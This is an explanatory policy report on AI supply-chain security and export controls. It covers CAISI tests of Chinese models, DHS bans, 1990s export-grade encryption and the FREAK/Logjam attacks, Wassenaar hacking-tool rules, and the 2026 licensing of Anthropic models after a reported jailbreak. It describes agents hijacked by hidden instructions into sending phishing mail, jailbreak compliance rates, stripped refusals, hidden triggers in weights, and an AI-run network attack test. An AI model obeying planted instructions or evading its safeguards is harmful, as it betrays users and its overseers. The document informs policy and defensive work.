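A matching hash does not show that Z.AI trained the model honestly. Z.AI calculated the hash from the finished file, so it would still match if the company had built in a hidden trigger or an employee had poisoned the training data. NCSC-NZ gives the same warning about data, where the check covers integrity "against the source" but not earlier changes.

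A stricter check, which the agencies call a reproducible build, would be to rebuild the model from its parts and compare the result with the original. Programmers do this with ordinary software, but to do it with a large language model, the insurer would need the training data and thousands of chips. Even then, small differences in the calculations could produce slightly different weights.

### Where the guidance also serves export control

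The March guidance is meant to protect whoever follows it, not to control exports or deny capability to a rival. An organisation could follow all of it and still lawfully run a Chinese model or rent its spare chips to a Chinese company.

Some of the measures serve both purposes all the same.

An organisation that keeps an inventory of its models, software and hardware will notice sooner if something is missing. If a data centre's inventory listed each chip by serial number, inspectors could compare it with the seller's records. However, the guidance concentrates on models and software, so the operator would have to add chips on its own initiative.

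**Access limits.** The agencies advise organisations to consider who can access their sensitive data, models and hardware, and to give software only the permissions it needs. If a company develops its own models, these limits also make it harder for an intruder or a bribed employee to copy the weights.

**Supplier ownership.** The agencies list ownership among the main things to assess, because an owner can influence how a product behaves and ownership may change. They also advise identifying manufacturers, distributors and subcontractors. Export rules such as the headquarters rule and the Affiliates Rule depend on who owns the customer rather than the supplier, but the research is much the same. A data-centre operator that can trace a supplier to its parent company can therefore do the same for a tenant.

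These benefits are greatest at the few organisations that hold something a rival wants, mainly AI developers, chip sellers and data centres.

### US government tests of Chinese models

Few buyers can test a large model thoroughly, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has done some of this work for them. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models. By late October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

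CAISI published its first evaluation on 30 September 2025. As NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes, it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The results that concern a buyer's security were poor:

- **Hijacking:** An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email, may read a message in which an attacker has hidden instructions. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to obey. In the simulations they sent phishing emails and passed on login details.
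- **Jailbreaking:** With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models.
- **Propaganda:** DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. iHLS reports that this test used 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, and that the pattern was the same in English and Chinese.

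Later Chinese models did better on some of these tests. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on the model, and none of the best ones succeeded. When an automated system searched for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American ones. CAISI ran downloaded weights on its own servers rather than using Z.AI's online service, so the results apply to companies that host the model themselves. Propaganda has also varied. In late 2025 CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when asked in Chinese, but only 7% in English.

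People still cite the figure of 12, though newer models have replaced the ones it describes. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the think tank CNAS repeated it in June 2026, nine months after the test, as a fact about DeepSeek-based agents in general. A buyer should look for results on the exact version it plans to use.

CAISI also measures how capable the models are. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks, two of them non-public so that developers could not train on the questions. It combined the results with a method from school testing that estimates a model's ability and each task's difficulty together:

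probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high:

10^(460 ÷ 400) ≈ 14

On a task that DeepSeek's V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models, while the benchmarks DeepSeek chose put it about two months behind. V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, which helps explain why companies use it anyway.

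CAISI has a stake in the results of its tests because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also writes the export controls. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, used the first evaluation to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that CAISI shows a widening gap between American and Chinese models, while an index from the private firm Artificial Analysis shows a fairly steady one. However, CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and it published findings that favour the Chinese models, including those on price and on GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking.

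Some newer tests concern danger to other people more than to the user. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute and the American centre CAISI had Moonshot's Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, but it finished the attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. NIST assessed Z.AI's newer GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and about four months behind leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

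### Bans on Chinese AI products

In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them. It published the order on 19 October. The order excludes the Defense Department and, according to Cybernews' *US bans DeepSeek AI products from federal agencies* (2026), the office that oversees the intelligence agencies. BOL News' *Trump Bans DeepSeek AI for US Federal Agencies* reports that a Pentagon IT agency had already moved to block DeepSeek in January 2025 and that Congress restricted it in intelligence systems that December.

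Agencies had 60 days from the July order to ask for an exception, so the deadline had passed by the time the public learned of it. CISA reviews the requests.

DHS gave two main reasons. The first is that DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the government has wide powers to obtain companies' data, so it could use officials' prompts as intelligence. The second is that the models could contain malware or other flaws. The department cited research that found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app, but those vulnerabilities are not evidence of malware in the model weights.

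The order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", as quoted in TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*. This presumably includes products from an American firm that runs DeepSeek's weights on American servers. It is less clear whether the order covers a product whose maker trained another model on DeepSeek's answers, since such a product contains none of DeepSeek's weights.

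*DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that tracking down these products is a major challenge. An agency could search its own records for them if it had required an AI bill of materials from each supplier. Otherwise, it would have to ask every supplier and rely on the answers.

The order names no developers except DeepSeek and its affiliates, so it does not by itself stop an agency from using models from Alibaba, Moonshot or Z.AI. Private companies and individuals can still use DeepSeek. Several states, including New York, Tennessee and Virginia, have their own bans, and Belgium, Italy and Taiwan forbid officials to use DeepSeek.

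Rules on other Chinese technology go further, because they apply to private buyers too. According to The Straits Times' *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, has banned imports of new models of Chinese drones and consumer routers. In July 2026 it voted to bar sales of devices that contain key hardware from Chinese companies it considers a security risk. Under the March guidance, by contrast, organisations judge their suppliers for themselves.

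### Whether the bans slow a rival

Banning a developer's AI from official devices deprives the developer of some revenue and some conversations it could learn from, but not of chips, researchers or know-how. The lost revenue is probably very small, since several agencies had avoided DeepSeek since early 2025 and anyone can download its models for free.

Chinese developers also do not depend much on sales for funding. CAISI notes that Z.AI had revenue of $105 million in 2025 but a market value of $65 billion in July 2026. A company in that position can pay for chips by selling shares, and losing a few customers would make little difference.

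Official warnings have not stopped private use either. Seven of the ten most-used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects developers to hundreds of models, were Chinese open-weight models, according to Mozilla figures reported by Tom's Hardware. OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices, so its traffic overstates Chinese models' share of the whole market.

The federal order could also affect private firms, because a software company that sells to both them and the government may drop DeepSeek from all its products to avoid maintaining two versions. CNAS argues that China gains influence when other countries come to depend on its cheap, open models, and a ban limits that dependence inside the government. But the ban still mainly protects users. To seriously reduce a Chinese developer's income, a ban would have to cover private business in many countries, and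 even then the developer could keep training models.

### The reply that open-weight models can be run locally

Critics of such bans reply that anyone can download an open-weight model, inspect it and run it on their own servers. Running it this way largely removes the worry about data, because an agency's prompts cannot reach DeepSeek from a network with no route to China. CAISI tests Chinese models on its own servers, and the American company behind the coding tool Cursor built a model on top of a Chinese one. DHS's argument about servers in China is therefore a good reason to ban DeepSeek's app and online service, but a weak reason to ban weights that an agency runs itself.

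Inspection achieves much less. Engineers can read the software that runs a model, but the weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can reliably tell from them whether the model has a hidden trigger. A locally run model can also obey an attacker's instructions hidden in the messages it reads, even if its maker had no part in the attack.

An organisation that runs a model locally must handle access controls, logging, monitoring and security tests itself, according to eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*. It can add safeguards that the developer left out, but anyone with the weights can also remove the existing ones. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, describes how Anthropic's researchers weakened GLM-5.3's refusals while leaving it able to do most normal tasks.

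Many organisations cannot run the largest models on their own hardware. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists a setup with at least 64 AI chips. Most users will therefore go through a hosting company, and they need to find out where that company is and who owns it.

American open-weight models could also contain hidden triggers, since a buyer cannot verify their training either. But an American court can hold an American developer responsible, and Beijing cannot order that developer to cooperate. How much this difference matters depends on what the model can do. A hidden trigger could do little harm in a Chinese model that only sorts public comments on an isolated server. If the same model can send email and change records, one successful trigger could be serious, and an agency has good reason to refuse the model even without proof that a trigger exists.

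## Earlier export rules that hindered security work

An export control aimed at an adversary can also hinder security work at home. In the 1990s, US limits on exported encryption put a weakness into web software that remained after the limits were relaxed and still endangered ordinary users in 2015. That year, the government also proposed a control on hacking tools that might have required researchers to get a licence before telling a foreign company about a flaw in its product. The government fixed this problem by rewriting the control.

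### Short keys for export

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of binary digits, or bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. If a cipher (a method of encryption) has no hidden shortcut, an attacker has to try keys until one works.

*Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996) reported that US policy generally limited exported mass-market software to 40-bit keys and required case-by-case approval for stronger products. The limit gave foreign customers some protection while leaving the NSA able to read their messages.

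A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion, and an attacker finds the right one on average after trying half of them. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that tested 92 billion keys a second, according to Microsoft's *Symmetric Key Length*. At that rate, a 40-bit key lasts about six seconds:

2^39 ÷ 92,000,000,000 per second ≈ 6 seconds

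A 128-bit key would last far longer than the age of the universe:

2^127 ÷ 92,000,000,000 per second ≈ 1.8 × 10^27 seconds ≈ 59 billion billion years

Blaze and colleagues pointed out that encrypting with a 128-bit key typically takes little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit key, so users gained almost nothing from the shorter key.

By the end of 1995, people outside the NSA could also break 40-bit encryption. Two French graduate students had recovered a key from Netscape's web software in a few days, using idle time on their school's computers. Blaze and colleagues calculated that a $400 card could recover a 40-bit key in about five hours, at eight cents a key if the card ran continuously for three years.

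### Why the government relaxed the limits

Congress had asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study the policy. The council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) urged the government to promote the wide use of encryption, because businesses, individuals and public agencies needed it to protect their information. According to Tech Monitor, the report also argued that the controls were hurting American companies and that foreign competitors would probably sell customers the strong encryption that American firms could not.

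The council recommended relaxing the controls progressively rather than abolishing them. Its recommendations, which circulated online as the *NRC Cryptography Report* (1996), would have made products with 56-bit keys easy to export and let approved companies buy stronger products if they were willing to give access to decrypted information in response to lawful requests.

The proposed 56-bit limit was soon outdated. Blaze and colleagues had already warned that a business spending $300,000 on custom chips could find a 56-bit key in about three hours. Two years after the council reported, the Electronic Frontier Foundation's machine found one in 56 hours. Any fixed limit had this problem, because computers kept getting faster while the exported products stayed in use.

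In January 2000 the government let companies export most retail encryption products with keys of any length after a technical review, except to a few countries it accused of sponsoring terrorism. The earlier limits on key length no longer suited an economy that was moving online, and they were not stopping people abroad from getting strong encryption.

### How the weak modes survived

Browsers and websites protect their connections with a standard called TLS, the successor to SSL. At the start of each connection, the browser lists the encryption methods it supports and the server picks one. The designers of SSL and TLS included weak "export" methods alongside the strong ones to comply with US rules.

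A later version of TLS dropped the export methods, but programmers left the code for them in widely used software, and many servers still accepted them to support old browsers. Modern browsers never requested export methods, so this seemed harmless until 2015, when researchers published two attacks that forced browsers to use them.

Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues (2017), in *A Messy State of the Union*, describe the attack called FREAK. It exploits the export version of RSA, a method that lets a browser send a secret to a server it has never contacted before. RSA needs much longer keys than the ciphers above, because attackers have faster methods than trying every key. The export version had a limit of 512 bits, and researchers had first broken a key of that size in 1999. The attack works as follows:

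1. A browser asks a website for a connection with ordinary RSA. An attacker who controls part of the network, such as a Wi-Fi hotspot, intercepts the request and asks the server for export RSA instead.
2. The server sends a 512-bit key with its digital signature, and the attacker passes it on.
3. Because of a bug, the browser accepts the weak key even though it did not ask for one.
4. The attacker breaks the key and can then read and change everything the user and the website send each other.

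The researchers broke such keys within hours on rented cloud computers. Many servers reused the same key for days, so an attacker could break it in advance and then attack every vulnerable browser that connected. Most mobile browsers and a majority of desktop ones had the bug.

*Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) traces the other attack, Logjam, to the design of TLS itself rather than a bug in the browser. Logjam targets Diffie-Hellman, which a browser and a server use to agree on a secret key over an open network. The server signs the numbers it sends, but the signature does not cover whether it has chosen the ordinary or the export version of Diffie-Hellman. An attacker can therefore ask the server for the export version and present its reply to the browser as the ordinary one.

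The numbers include a large prime, and 92% of the popular sites that supported the export method used one of two 512-bit primes. After spending a week on calculations for each prime, the researchers could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds.

Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet for servers that accepted export RSA, and the Logjam team did the same for export Diffie-Hellman. Both sets of figures date from March 2015:

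| Attack | Share of servers with certificates that browsers trust | Share of the million most popular sites |
|---|---|---|
| FREAK | 36.7% | 9.6% |
| Logjam | 3.4% | 8.4% |

These figures count servers that an attacker could have exploited, not known attacks. The FREAK figure for trusted servers soon fell to 6.5%. According to Cryptography Engineering's *Attack of the week* (2015), most of the affected servers seemed to belong to companies that deliver web content for others, which were already removing the export methods. The vulnerable sites had included those of the White House, the FBI's tip line and the NSA, which the government had meant to help by keeping exported keys short.

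Programmers were also partly responsible, because they had fifteen years to delete the old code and FREAK depended partly on their mistakes. But nobody would have written the weak encryption methods without the export rule. Adrian and colleagues conclude that the 512-bit keys were meant to be breakable only by the NSA, but that two decades of advances in computing and mathematics enabled many others to break them.

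### The 2015 proposal on hacking tools

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states that agree on lists of weapons and sensitive goods to control. It had 41 members in 2015, including the United States and Russia. Each member writes the lists into its own law. In 2013 the group added tools for "intrusion software" to the lists. Such software gets past a device's protections to take data or change how its programs run.

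The members wanted to restrict companies that sell spyware to governments. They controlled the systems used to create, deliver or operate intrusion software, and the technology (in export law, the technical knowledge) needed to develop it. They did not control the software itself. However, researchers often prove that a flaw is real by writing an exploit, code that uses the flaw to break in, and this work requires much of the same knowledge.

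The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) proposed requiring a licence to export these items to any country except Canada, with almost no exemptions. It stated that the controlled technology included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". The proposal also covered some penetration-testing products, which organisations use to attack their own networks and find weaknesses before criminals do.

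Suppose a researcher in Texas finds a flaw in a German company's email program. To fix it, the company needs to know exactly how an attacker could use it. Under the proposal, the researcher might have needed a licence to send that explanation to Germany. Sharing it with an Indian colleague in the same office might also have required one, as a deemed export.

A licence can take weeks or months, during which criminals who have found the same flaw can exploit it. BIS also proposed a presumption of denial for items with "zero-day" capabilities, which exploit flaws that have no fix yet and that researchers most urgently need to report. Published information is generally outside the EAR, so a researcher might have been freer to post the details where criminals could read them than to send them privately to the affected company.

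BIS expected to soften the effect by issuing broad licences to certain users and destinations. It also admitted that it did not know the rule's impact, and asked companies whether the rule would hinder legitimate research or the protection of their networks. Many of the almost 300 comments it received objected that the wording covered more than its drafters intended, that the rule placed a heavy burden on legitimate business, and that the control on technology could cripple security research.

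Privacy International, which supported the controls, explained in *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) that they were aimed at targeted surveillance tools, also known as "state trojans", but found that the US text lacked strong and clear protection for research.

### How the exemptions work

BIS could not fix the problem alone, because much of the wording came from Wassenaar. The United States went back to the group in 2016 and 2017, and in December 2017 the members published three changes. They narrowed the control on tools to those for "command and control" of intrusion software, which fits malicious use more closely. They excluded products that provide only basic software updates. And they exempted technology that people exchange for either of two purposes:

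- **Vulnerability disclosure:** finding, reporting or analysing a flaw with the people responsible for fixing it, in order to get it fixed.
- **Cyber incident response:** exchanging necessary information about a security incident with the people responsible for dealing with it.

The US version, the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021), took effect in March 2022. The researcher in Texas can now send the explanation to Germany without a licence. The exemption for technology applies no matter who receives it, so it would also cover a report to a Chinese government agency responsible for fixing the flaw.

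BIS treats the tools themselves more strictly, since a buyer can use them immediately. A new licence exception lets companies send them to most countries without applying for a licence. It does not cover sales to government users in a long list of countries, including China and Russia, though it allows some sales to allies on the list, such as Israel and Taiwan. Sales to private users in China and Russia generally need a licence too, unless the buyer is a bank, insurer, hospital or subsidiary of an American company, or needs the tool to report a flaw or respond to an attack. The exception never applies if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a system without the owner's permission.

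BIS received only 12 comments on this version, which suggests the changes had met most of the earlier objections. One company complained that it would have to check whether foreign bug-bounty hunters, who find flaws for a reward, were working for a government. BIS agreed that exporters would sometimes have to do this but kept the requirement because, it argued, a restricted government could otherwise obtain the tools through people acting on its behalf (Federal Register, 2022).

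Other commenters thought the exemptions were too narrow because researchers also share information that is not tied to fixing a particular flaw. BIS replied that much of what they described was not controlled in the first place, and promised to clarify this in guidance. That may satisfy a large company with export lawyers, but an independent researcher is more likely to be unsure what the rules allow and withhold information.

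BIS estimated that the rule would lead to 170 additional licence applications a year, at a total paperwork cost of $2,520:

170 applications × 29.6 minutes ≈ 84 hours

84 hours × $30 = $2,520

One commenter called this a gross underestimate, though nobody offered a better figure. The calculation covers only the time spent filling in forms, and a company may spend much more working out whether it needs a licence.

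### The case for the controls

Spyware sold to a repressive government can irreversibly expose its critics and their contacts. A licence requirement lets officials ask who the buyer is before the sale. The law firm Wiley Rein's *Commerce Department Issues Long-Awaited Rule on Cybersecurity, Hacking Tools* (2021) quotes the Commerce Department's aim of ensuring that American companies "are not fueling authoritarian practices". The same tools can also be used for espionage or to shut down networks, so the United States has both a moral and a security interest in who gets them.

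The hacking-tool controls also avoid some of the commercial harm that the encryption limits caused. Because Wassenaar members agree on the list, a company in France or Japan should face restrictions similar to an American company's. But sellers outside the group can still take business from companies in member countries, and members apply the list differently.

The case for the encryption limits is that strong encryption protects hostile governments and terrorists as well as banks. Each year that weak encryption remained the default abroad may have let the NSA read messages it would otherwise have missed, though outsiders cannot judge how valuable those messages were. But the limits could work only against people who relied on the encryption in exported American products, and the most careful adversaries were the least likely to rely on it.

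### Three tests for harm to defenders

The two cases suggest three questions to ask about any export control that affects security:

| Rule | Did it weaken the product? | Did it catch information that defenders must share quickly? | Did it exempt defensive use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption limits of the 1990s | Yes | This was not its main effect | Only narrowly, such as 56-bit keys for some financial transactions |
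| 2015 proposal on hacking tools | No | Yes | Hardly at all |
| 2021 rule on hacking tools | No | Mostly not | Yes |

Weakening the product does the most lasting damage, because the weakened code can stay on millions of computers after a government changes the rule. It also harms people the rule was not meant to affect. American and foreign computers had to connect to each other, so software on both sides included the weak encryption methods. An exemption for American users would not have protected them if an attacker could trick their browsers into using the export version.

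A rule that delays the sharing of information is easier to fix. The 2015 proposal never took effect, and negotiators removed most of the danger by adding a few definitions. BIS had asked for comments first, which helped because officials had not foreseen how much ordinary security work the text would cover.

Researchers need exemptions that are clear enough to rely on without a lawyer, but each exemption is also a possible loophole. In 2022 BIS noticed that a seller could add encryption to a hacking tool and export it under the more generous exception for encryption products. It closed that gap by forbidding sellers from using either exception for tools they know are meant for unauthorised break-ins.

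Most current controls on AI chips do not weaken security. When Nvidia slowed the connections between the chips it sold to China, customers got less performance, but their data was no easier to steal. A function that can disable a chip remotely would be more like the weakened export encryption in TLS, because an attacker could exploit it long after the policy behind it had changed. A licence requirement on an AI model, such as the one the government imposed on Anthropic in June 2026, need not change the product, but it can still hurt defenders who use the model to find and fix flaws if they have no exemption.

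## The June 2026 licence requirement on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to any foreign person. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model (one of the most advanced available). Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones in time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Unlike the current controls on hacking tools, the requirement had no exemption for people who find and repair software flaws.

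### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards meant to stop users from accessing those abilities.

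The US government helped test Fable 5 before its launch. A person close to Anthropic said officials had also approved its release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

On 11 June Andy Jassy, chief executive of Amazon, called Treasury Secretary Bessent. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Jassy worried that people could jailbreak the new models. Officials contacted Anthropic the next day. A source close to the company told Fox Business that the officials asked it to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes and gave no details.

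An is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Lutnick arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It required a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). A foreign person is broadly any company incorporated outside the United States or any individual who is not a US citizen or lawful resident, so the requirement covered many of Anthropic's own engineers. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations.

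Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign accounts would not have been enough, because an American company may have foreign employees, or software that passes their requests to the model automatically. Anthropic disabled both models that evening and kept its other models running.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The list had more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Anthropic described them as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed restricted until 30 June, when Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both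 models. Anthropic began restoring public access the next day.

### What officials feared, and Anthropic's reply

In his first letter, Lutnick based the requirement on a risk that military-intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Such an agency could not normally get Mythos 5, but it might open a Fable 5 account under a false name. If it also got past the safeguards, it might use the model to find unknown flaws in American networks and write code to exploit them.

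Amazon's researchers had reported a way around the safeguards, and the two sides disagreed about how serious it was. Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, said the workaround enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked Mythos's full cyber abilities through Fable. One official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything.

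In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and the flaws it had exposed minor and already known. The company later tested other models on the same material and reported that several weaker ones could find the same flaws. It also reported that every model it tried could reproduce the single exploit in the report, including Haiku 4.5, one of its own weaker models, and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot.

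Anthropic's comparison is specific enough for anyone with the report to check, while the government published no technical evidence. But the comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers found, and a well-funded intelligence agency might have got further. Officials also had a reason to act before they were sure, since nobody can recall an exploit once an attacker has it. Anthropic replied that no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak, so withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to every company.

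In July Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre (S&P Global, 2026).

Some critics suspected a motive other than security. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk. CyberScoop reported that Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, questioned whether objective security concerns were behind the June order, given the administration's open hostility to Anthropic and its record of weakening other export controls. In August a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon's designation and a related government-wide ban were unlawful retaliation,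 according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*.

That ruling concerned a different action and does not show why Commerce acted in June. A simple vendetta is less likely because the government lifted the requirement in under three weeks and, that same month, asked OpenAI to limit its new model. However, OpenAI received only a request, while the order to Anthropic carried criminal penalties.

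### New safeguards and new commitments

Fable 5 relies partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic sets them to also block some requests that are probably harmless. This leaves a safety margin, so a user who slips past the classifier in a minor way still gets nothing dangerous. Anthropic made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

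Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that judgement included the old safeguards, it is harder to see why they justified a worldwide shutdown, but the only account of CAISI's view available here is Anthropic's.

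Anthropic also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each one on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how much skill and effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily an attacker could discover or obtain it.

The June jailbreak would score low on the first point by Anthropic's account and high by Sacks's. With an agreed scale, both sides would have known which tests to run, though the scale itself would not have settled who was right about the facts.

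The withdrawal came with conditions. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to restore the requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises.

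Anthropic's own list is more detailed. The company will give the government early access to any model that significantly advances capabilities relevant to national security, and to that model's safeguards. It will tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, show them its threat reports before publication, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to work with other developers on a voluntary security standard. The government obtained these commitments, which have no end date, through a requirement that lasted 18 days and without writing a rule.

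### Whether access to a model is an export

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the June letter cited two legal grounds.

The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that they said the Act requires. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also asked whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard. Kessler said in July that there had been no interagency review and that an is-informed letter did not need one.

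The second ground is section 744.22 of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. This matches the fear Lutnick described. But Mayer Brown notes that nobody had used the section before to justify a requirement covering every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

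Both grounds apply only if something is exported or transferred. When a customer in Paris sends Fable 5 a question, the customer gets an answer and never receives the weights. BIS had considered similar services in three advisory opinions:

- **2009:** This was the advice that renting out computing power is not in itself an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) added that the provider therefore does not have to ask about its customers' nationality.
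- **2011:** A cloud provider does not need deemed-export licences for foreign IT staff who maintain its systems.
- **2014:** A foreign customer who uses software on an American server without downloading it does not receive an export of software, although "there may be export of technology". This is from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014).

All three opinions were still on BIS's website in June 2026. Anthropic had to shut down its service because it lacked a nationality check that BIS had told cloud providers they did not need. However, each opinion answered only a particular company's question, and none covered a service that could write a working cyberattack on request. Nixon Peabody's *Export Controls Alert* (2011) had warned that BIS's advice covered only a few situations.

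Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things that Commerce might be trying to control.

The model weights are the easiest item to treat as technology under the EAR. If a foreign engineer at Anthropic handles them directly, that could well be a deemed export, and sending a copy to a data centre abroad would be an ordinary export. But a control on weights, like the repealed 4E091, would not affect customers, who never receive them.

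The EAR defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use something. A model's answer might meet that definition if it gives a foreign user instructions for building a controlled hacking tool. This is the best argument for the government, and it fits the reservation in the 2014 opinion. But the June letter restricted the models as a whole and named no type of answer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the dangerous answers did not yet exist, and that BIS said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology does not count as releasing it.

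Commerce could argue that distillation makes using a model equivalent to receiving it. The Harvard essay compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes recover the human-readable source code from object code, yet the EAR does not treat showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should be treated differently from the possibility of recovering source code.

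The government's case therefore looks reasonable for foreign staff who handle the weights and weak for most customers. As with rented chips, the pending Remote Access Security Act suggests that BIS did not already have power over remote use. Rozenshtein called the legal authority "plausible", but he wrote on 15 June, before the letter's text was public. He too doubted that remote use of a model was an export.

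A court nearly had to decide whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company with some Canadian developers working in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It argued that the order went beyond what the 2018 Act allows and restricted "informational materials", which a separate sanctions law protects from this kind of control. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports that Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, was worried about the precedent and asked what would stop the government from doing the same to OpenAI.

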